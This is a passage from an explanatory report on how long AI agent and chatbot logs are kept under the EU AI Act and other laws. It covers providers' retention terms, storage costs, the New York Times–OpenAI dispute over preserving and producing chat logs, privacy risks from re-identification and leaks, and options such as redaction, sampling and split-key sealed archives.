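The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, adds a way to extend the retention period in individual cases. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can order the operators it supervises to keep the data and documents needed to check their compliance. Operators that ignore an order can be fined. This helps if the AI Office learns of a problem early, but an order can't recover logs that have already been deleted.

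### Duties to investigate and explain

Providers must report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property, within the deadlines set out on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for the most widespread incidents. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

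The provider must then investigate without delay. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Replaying a run on a separate copy seems to be allowed, but editing the live system prompt to see whether the problem goes away could destroy evidence. The Article doesn't specify which records the investigation should use. Without a good log, a provider may have to report only a likely causal link when it might otherwise have established one in days.

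A person affected by a decision has a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right covers most Annex III systems. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

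This right is narrow. The pump company could tell a rejected applicant that software had ranked the applications, that a recruiter had interviewed the top ten, and that the applicant had too little experience with castings. That might well satisfy Article 86 without anyone finding out why the software ranked the applicant eleventh. Without a log, nobody could check whether the stated reason had affected the ranking. Mahale agrees that the Article doesn't require an account of which component caused the output. He also notes that the duty falls on the deployer, although the provider usually knows more about how the system works.

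### The gap in dates

The EU had planned to apply all these rules on 2 August 2026, except those for Annex I products. In July 2026, it postponed the record-keeping duties but not the duties to investigate and explain.

| Duty | Article | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging | 12 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Keep logs for at least six months | 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
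| Give authorities access to logs | 21 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Report and investigate serious incidents | 73 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Explain individual decisions | 86 | 2 August 2026 | Not covered |

According to the amendment, the date was changed because standards, guidance and the setting up of national authorities were delayed, and keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs too much. Mahale counts about 16 months in which providers of Annex III systems must investigate the causes of incidents and deployers must explain their decisions, although the Act doesn't yet require anyone to keep logs.

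The gap will last much longer for some systems. The amended Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the logging rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. A vendor could therefore launch an applicant-ranking system in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without building in the required logging. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Many systems will probably lose the exemption because AI products change often, but disputes are likely over what counts as a significant change.

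The wording of this exemption also raises doubts about duties that are supposed to apply now. It states that "this Regulation", and not just the logging rules, applies to operators of existing high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the new date. The only exception is for the Act's bans on certain practices. Read literally, this would suspend Articles 73 and 86 for every high-risk system on sale today. Against this reading, the EU left the dates of those two articles unchanged, which would have been pointless if they could apply to almost nothing until December 2027. Mahale treats both as in force, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. A deployer that relied on the literal reading to refuse an explanation would be taking a legal risk.

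The amendment moved AI in machinery, which matters to a pump manufacturer, out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add matching requirements, including ones on logs and incidents, to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

### Longer periods in other laws

Older record-keeping rules often set longer periods than the AI Act because legislators wrote them with audits and lawsuits in mind. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires securities brokers to keep many of their basic records for six years and their business communications for three. An email that an AI agent sends to a client about a trade is a business communication. It is less clear that the rule, which was written for the firm's books and correspondence, covers every search and tool call the agent made before sending the email. A firm could therefore comply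 by keeping the email without keeping a record of the steps that led to it.

Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years, along with other personnel records. This covers both the data that goes into a system and the data that results from its use. A Californian employer that rejected an applicant in January would therefore still have the data in September, and for more than three years after that.

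China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, normally require providers to label AI-generated content visibly. Providers may leave out the visible label if a user asks, but they must then keep a log of the request for at least six months. The rules also require a hidden label in the file's metadata with the provider's name or code and a number for the content. If the metadata survives, an investigator could use that number to find the provider's record, but the provider may have deleted the record after six months.

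### Guidance for agents

International guidance treats record-keeping for agents as a shared responsibility. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities agreed after scientists, companies and government bodies met in May. It calls for research on identifying and authenticating agents so that others can trace their actions. A companion report on AI agents includes auditability, traceable identity and human oversight among its ten principles for managing risk.

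The Consensus describes responsibility as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and concludes that none of them can make agents trustworthy alone. Cloud platforms are easy to overlook. If the pump company rents its model through a cloud platform instead of directly from the developer, the platform may keep its own logs and delete them on its own schedule. The pump company would then have to check two retention policies for the same model call.

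Bengio and colleagues describe the Consensus as a scientific document, not a policy one, so it doesn't require anyone to keep records. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Developers probably need stronger incentives to keep logs too, since they can already store prompts and tool results without new research.

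### What AI providers keep

Where no law sets a retention period, the provider's terms determine how long it keeps its copy. The table gives terms that three large providers published in 2025. Some of the figures may have changed since.

| Type of use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months by default |
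| Business chat products | Customer's administrator can set the period | Customer's administrator can set the period | Customer's administrator can set the period |
| API (access for customers' own software) | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days for the paid Gemini API |
| Longer storage | Five years if a consumer allows training; two years for content flagged as breaking the rules | Longer where security or the law requires it | Up to three years for consumer chats that a human reviewer has seen |

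The 30-day periods in this table start at different times. For a consumer chat with Anthropic or OpenAI, the 30 days begin when the user deletes the chat. If the purchasing manager had drafted the contract in an ordinary chat and never deleted it, she could probably still open the conversation in September. For the API, the period begins with the request. If the company's own software had called the model on 14 January, the provider's copy could be gone by 13 February, or by 10 March if the period were 55 days.

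Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers after responding, except where needed for legal duties or to deal with misuse. Customers usually want this to protect confidential material. But the customer then has the only copy from the start, so it can't recover anything missing from its own log. It also loses a check on its vendor, because Dai and colleagues' comparison requires the provider's stored copies.

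The longest periods in the table don't necessarily help an investigator. Providers keep flagged conversations to enforce their rules, but they are unlikely to flag one about an ordinary supply contract. They keep other conversations for up to five years to train models, and may separate that data from the user's account first. The text of clause 14 might then still exist in a training dataset, but the pump company would have no practical way to ask for it.

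These periods can be compared by the earliest date on which each rule or policy, if it applied, would let the keeper delete a record made on 14 January.

| Rule or policy | Minimum or usual period | Could be gone by | Certain to survive until September? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API terms of Anthropic and OpenAI (2025) | Up to 30 days | 13 February | No |
| Paid Gemini API (2025) | 55 days | 10 March | No |
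| EU AI Act | At least six months | Mid-July | No |
| China's rule on unlabelled content | At least six months | Mid-July | No |
| US brokers' business communications | Three years | January, three years later | Yes |
| California's employment rules | Four years | January, four years later | Yes |

None of the laws in the table covers the pump company's contract agent, so the company has to choose its own retention period. Eight months would be too short, because the foundry could also deliver later instalments late, and a dispute might begin long after the last delivery. The company would do better to count from the end of the contract than from the date of the run, and to keep the log for as long as either side could still bring a claim. It would also have to copy what it needs from the provider within days of each run, because the provider will usually have deleted its copy by the time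 the company knows which runs matter.

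## Costs: storage, privacy and disclosure in court

If the pump company keeps each contract's log until the deadline for suing over the contract has passed, it may hold some logs for a decade. Storing the text is cheap. It costs more to search old logs, protect the people named in them and give the logs to an opponent's lawyers.

### Storing the text

A token of English text takes up about four bytes. A provider that handles a trillion tokens a day would add 4 terabytes a day, or 1.46 petabytes a year. At $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing one year's text costs about $29,000 a month, and each further year of retention adds the same amount to the monthly bill.

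The largest providers handle far more. Google announced in October 2025 that it was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 62 petabytes a year, and its volume has probably grown since. Amazon's list price for storing large amounts of data that customers can read immediately has long been about $0.021 per gigabyte per month. Its cheapest archive, which takes hours to retrieve data, has cost about $0.001. At those prices, an outside customer would pay about $1.3 million a month to keep a year of Google's text immediately readable, or about $62,000 a month to keep it in the archive.

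Much of an agent's log is repeated text, because the software usually sends the whole conversation so far with every model call. If a run has 100 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the requests contain 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Storing each passage once and referring to it by its hash after that would take about a fiftieth of the space.

### Probabilities, images and snapshots

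For replays, Mahale's specification also calls for recording the model's probabilities at each random draw. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and each probability takes two bytes, the full distribution for one token takes 200,000 bytes, 50,000 times as much as the token itself. At a trillion tokens a day, a year of full distributions would fill 73 exabytes and cost about $1.5 billion a month to store.

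Storing only the probability of each chosen token takes two bytes per token, half as much as the text. That is enough for a trainer to calculate how likely the model was to write the recorded text. An investigator could keep the 20 most probable tokens at each position to see what else the model might have written, which takes about 120 bytes per position. Anyone who still has the model and can get repeatable output from it can recompute the full probability distributions from the stored text.

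The table shows invented but realistic sizes for the pump company, assuming 500 runs a year. Each run has 100 model calls and 100,000 tokens of new text, half of it written by the model.

| Part of the record | One run | 500 runs | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text, stored once | 0.4 MB | 0.2 GB | Under 1 cent |
| Every request in full | 20 MB | 10 GB | $0.20 |
| Probability of each chosen token | 0.1 MB | 0.05 GB | Under 1 cent |
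| Full distribution for each chosen token | 10 GB | 5 TB | $100 |
| Twenty scanned pages of 2 MB each | 40 MB | 20 GB | $0.40 |
| Full copy of a 20 GB disk before every call | 2 TB | 1 PB | $20,000 |
| One shared disk copy, then 50 MB of changes per call | 5 GB | 2.5 TB | $50 |

A scanned page takes as much space as 500,000 tokens of text. Tool results vary even more in size and can range from a one-letter rating to a database export of several gigabytes. The company could store only a hash of a large result, but it would then depend on the tool's operator to keep the original.

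Snapshots of the agent's environment are the only part of this record that could be expensive to store, and saving only the changes between snapshots avoids most of that expense. A company that says it can't afford to store its agents' text probably has a different objection to keeping it.

### An order to stop deleting

The longest public dispute over AI logs shows how large those other burdens can become. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. In April 2025, the courts combined a dozen of these cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The main question is whether training on copyrighted work counts as "fair use", which American law allows without permission.

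The logs bear on the narrower question of how often ChatGPT reproduces the publishers' articles in its answers. The publishers therefore needed a fair sample of ChatGPT's answers and didn't need to trace any single answer to the run that produced it.

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI keep its output logs. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work. On 13 May, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ..." in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (Wang, 2025). The order covered even chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete.

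OpenAI called this an "unprecedented" violation of privacy that would set a dangerous precedent. Wang declined to change the order. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan's *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, she thought it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate, or whether deleting some chats would bias a later sample. The worry about bias was reasonable, because the publishers were looking for people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall, and such people might delete their chats more often than others.

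The broad duty lasted four and a half months. It ended on 26 September under an agreement between the two sides, which the court approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, but the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The agreement also kept a narrower duty for accounts at listed domains.

### Twenty million conversations

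The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, in May 2025. OpenAI objected to the expense of a large sample and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step.

OpenAI then proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that might be relevant. In November 2025, Wang ordered the company to hand over the whole sample, with identifying details removed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she found that OpenAI hadn't explained how users' privacy was at risk, given the court's protective order. That order forbids the lawyers and experts who see the logs from disclosing them without permission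 or using them commercially.

OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider in a letter of 14 November, arguing that wholesale production would needlessly violate the privacy of millions of people. It also wrote that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the publishers answered that their lawyers and experts had followed the confidentiality rules for two years without giving OpenAI any cause for concern.

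Wang again ruled for the publishers. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that she found the logs relevant and the privacy safeguards sufficient. OpenAI (2025) then appealed to Stein, arguing that Wang had minimised privacy concerns she herself called sincere, and that the scale of the disclosure broke the rule requiring discovery to be proportionate. (Discovery is the stage at which each side must give the other its evidence.)

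Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He rejected both the privacy objection and OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had relied on an earlier wiretap case, but Stein considered the privacy interest in ChatGPT logs weaker because users had chosen to give their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. He reviewed Wang's rulings only for clear error, so his decision doesn't mean that every judge would order as much disclosure.

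OpenAI's offer to run the search itself would have exposed fewer private conversations, but OpenAI stood to gain if the search found nothing. One of its proposed methods, matching short runs of words, can miss a close paraphrase. A neutral expert could have run the search instead, although the two sides would still have had to agree on what to look for.

### Redactions and a forgotten dataset

OpenAI delivered the 20 million logs on 15 December 2025, before Stein had ruled, after using an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. These details come from a brief that the publishers filed jointly, as News Plaintiffs (2026). The publishers complain that the second version still hides some of their names and web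 domains, which makes it harder to search for their own articles.

On 9 March, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe the logs as recently discovered and anonymous, and report that the two sides were to discuss privacy safeguards in a confidential conference. The logs predate OpenAI's filter for blocking copied text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026), so they may contain more copying than later logs.

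The publishers' brief describes two older datasets of 78 million and 10 million conversations. OpenAI had removed personal details from the larger one by June 2023. The publishers argue that OpenAI spent months warning about the effort and privacy risk of preparing 20 million conversations when it already had a prepared set almost four times as large. OpenAI called the older data incomplete, unrepresentative and drawn from the same pool as the 20 million. In May 2026, it added that the publishers had been able to inspect the larger set since April 2025.

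Whoever is right, neither side seems to have had a good list of which logs existed. OpenAI had also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. Without such documentation, a log is hard to use, even for its owner's engineers.

### The dispute over missing logs

The publishers had already accused OpenAI of failing to preserve its logs when Lidgett (2026), in *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*, reported on the dispute in January. Wang left the question open in March. On 9 July 2026, the publishers filed a longer motion with these allegations:

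- OpenAI deleted billions of consumer conversations after the Times sued, including ones that users had deleted or marked as temporary.
- It deleted nearly all logs from its API.
- On at least 24 occasions, it compressed logs, tens of billions in all, so that nobody could search them.
- It let about 5 per cent of the conversations chosen for the 20 million sample be deleted after the May 2025 order, and replaced them with others.
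- It replaced a further share because of a processing error.

The publishers say that 10 per cent of the conversations, or over two million, were replaced. The readable figures in the public version of their brief are just over a million for the deletions and 731,402 for the error, which together make about 9 per cent. The rest may be in the brief's many blacked-out passages. The publishers also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had searched the web for news.

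The third allegation concerns an ordinary engineering choice by OpenAI to keep recent logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then delete them or compress them for cheaper storage. An OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, estimated that removing personal details from 20 million stored conversations would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of his time on it. He also said OpenAI had no system for searching a large set of logs for particular text. The publishers say his later testimony showed that the company had already built such tools and used them on the publishers' articles. Much of that testimony is blacked out, so outsiders can't judge how strong the contradiction is.

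The publishers asked the court to forbid OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million logs and to find that the logs contained, or would have contained, substantial copying. They also asked that the judge tell the jury about these findings and that OpenAI pay some of their legal costs. Under their request, the publishers could still use the sample to show examples of copying.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and an attempt to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). In its formal response in August, the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had spent hundreds of hours and millions of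 dollars on producing evidence. According to Mealey's' *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI argued that the publishers had based their request on routine practices and mischaracterised events.

Under the American rule on lost electronic evidence, the penalty depends partly on intent. If a party loses data it should have kept and the loss harms its opponent, a court may do what is needed to repair the harm. The court may tell a jury to assume the missing data was unfavourable only if the party meant to keep it from its opponent. Deleting logs on a schedule is normally lawful, but a company must suspend the schedule for relevant records once a lawsuit begins.

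In September, both sides asked for judgment without a trial. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million logs, or about one in 830,000 conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. If two million of the original conversations are missing, they would have to contain copying about 11 times as often as the rest to double the count. That seems unlikely but possible, since people trying to extract articles may be more likely to use temporary chats. The count also leaves out close paraphrases.

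No public ruling on the sanctions had emerged by November 2026. OpenAI's list of events in the case, which runs to 30 October, doesn't include one. Stein had not decided the fair-use question when Hendrix wrote on 11 November.

The dispute has cost far more than the storage. At 5,000 tokens each, the 20 million conversations would take up 400 gigabytes, which would cost $8 a month to store. The publishers count at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences on these issues. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, though that figure also covers a separate case against Perplexity and many issues other than logs.

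### Identifying people from anonymous chats

Removing names doesn't always make a record anonymous. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of them, a widow in Georgia, from searches about her town and people with her surname.

AOL's mistake was to keep each person's searches together. A sample of separate conversations is safer if nothing links those from the same person. For example, if OpenAI drew the 20 million conversations evenly from 20 billion, a user with 500 conversations would have an average of 0.5 conversations in the sample. But a single conversation can identify someone who pastes in a CV or describes a rare illness and a workplace. If only one conversation in 1,000 let a determined reader identify its author, the sample would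 still expose up to 20,000 people.

Language models have made it much easier to identify people from anonymous text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used models to match people's pseudonymous writing to their other online profiles. In the best case, they found 68 per cent of the people they sought, with 90 per cent of the proposed matches correct, while the best older method found almost nobody. Their agent also identified some participants in anonymised interviews published by Anthropic, which are closer to chat logs than forum posts are. The people in these tests had left plenty of public writing, so the rate for ordinary users would probably be lower.

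Standard redaction tools remove less than their users may assume. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues) found that a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in a set of medical questions. A reader can often work out a removed fact from the surrounding details. In the pump company's log, "a foundry in a town of 4,000 people that casts pump housings" identifies the supplier without naming it.

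There is no public evidence that anyone has identified a user from the logs in the OpenAI case. The publishers' lawyers also have much stronger reasons to obey the protective order than a stranger would have to refrain from identifying people in a public dataset. For most users, a leak is probably a greater danger than being identified by those lawyers.

### Leaks and a bankruptcy sale

Stored conversations have leaked in several ways. In March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with over a million log entries that included chat histories and secret keys. Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with the chatbot Grok because its "share" button created public pages.

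These incidents don't show how likely a particular log is to leak in a given year, and nobody seems to have measured that. A leak does more harm the longer logs are kept, since ten years of logs contain far more conversations than 30 days of logs. Leaked agent logs can do more harm than leaked chats because tool calls may contain passwords. A company can remove passwords when it writes the log, since later investigations are unlikely to need them.

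A company's promises about its logs may also not outlast the company. Character.AI, whose users talk to artificial companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that the attorneys general objected to treating those conversations as something to sell. In early December, a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI said in announcing the result that user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

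Families had sued the company over the deaths of users who were minors, so some of the most sensitive chats could also be important evidence. Deleting them to protect users' privacy could hurt a family's case.

### Keeping less, or keeping it out of reach

Redaction can preserve all three links between a document, a run, a step and a loss, but only if someone plans it with the later investigation in mind. A tool that masks every number would remove the 1 per cent from clause 14. The pump company could instead replace the foundry's name with "Supplier 17" everywhere and keep the list of real names in a separate system. The accounts department could then still match the September loss to the run. An exact replay would be impossible, because the model's input would contain "Supplier 17" instead of the foundry's name.

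With short retention and sampling, a provider deletes most logs early and keeps a random share for years. Suppose it handles a million runs a month and keeps 1 per cent. If 2 per cent of runs contain a certain fault, the 10,000 stored runs would show a rate between about 1.7 and 2.3 per cent. If only ten runs contain the fault, the sample has about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them. The January run would have a 1 per cent chance of being kept.

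A company is more likely to have the records it needs later if it keeps every high-stakes run and a small share of the others. If it also records the probability with which it kept each run, trainers can correct for the uneven sample with the same weighting they use for propensities. But the company has to choose which runs to keep before it knows their outcomes.

Aggregate analysis goes further and gives the analyst no individual records. Anthropic introduced one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The software then groups similar summaries, discards groups that are too small, and has a model describe each remaining group. Analysts read only these descriptions. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

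Such a system might reveal that hundreds of contract drafts had unusually low liability limits, and prompt an investigation while the logs still exist. It can't connect a particular signed contract to a particular run. It would also miss a template fault that affected only three contracts, because its privacy rule removes small groups.

Alternatively, the provider could give the record to the user and delete its own copy. In business, this works well for linking records to outcomes because the deployer usually learns the outcome first. But the provider can then no longer check for the same fault across its customers, and the user may lose or edit the file. The provider can make edits detectable by signing a hash of the record before handing it over. It would probably still withhold the full reasoning trace.

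Someone who wants to keep everything but prevent casual reading can encrypt the archive and split the key between several holders. Adi Shamir published a simple method in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The software picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x.

The first holder gets f(1) = 10, the second f(2) = 13 and the third f(3) = 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find its value at zero, which is 7. One holder alone learns nothing about that value, because a line through a single point can have any value at zero. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

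Requiring only two of the three holders also protects against loss. If each has a 5 per cent chance of losing their share over ten years, independently of the others, the chance that the archive becomes unreadable is about 0.7 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent if all three shares were needed.

Nobody can search the archive while it is sealed, so an engineer couldn't look through it for other contracts based on the 2022 template. A court could probably still order the company to ask the holders for their shares. If the archive were instead locked behind a calculation that no present computer can finish, a court couldn't get it opened, but the pump company couldn't open it in September either.

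| Remedy | Document to run | Run to instruction or step | Loss to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Yes, if hashes of the original text survive | Only if the decisive words survive | Yes, with consistent labels |
| Short retention with a 1% sample | For 1 run in 100 | For 1 run in 100 | For 1 run in 100 |
| Aggregate analysis | No | No | No |
| Record held by the user | Yes | Mostly, without the full reasoning trace | Yes |
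| Sealed archive | Yes, once opened | Yes, once opened | Yes, once opened |

The pump company could combine two of these. It could keep a short open index of each run's number, contract number, model version, template hash and dates. It could then seal the full text with a key split between itself, its auditor and an outside law firm. Staff could match a loss to a run, and list every contract that used the 2022 template, without reading anyone's conversation. They would unseal a run only when a dispute required it. This arrangement suits training on late results less well, because the trainer needs the full text of hundreds of runs at once.
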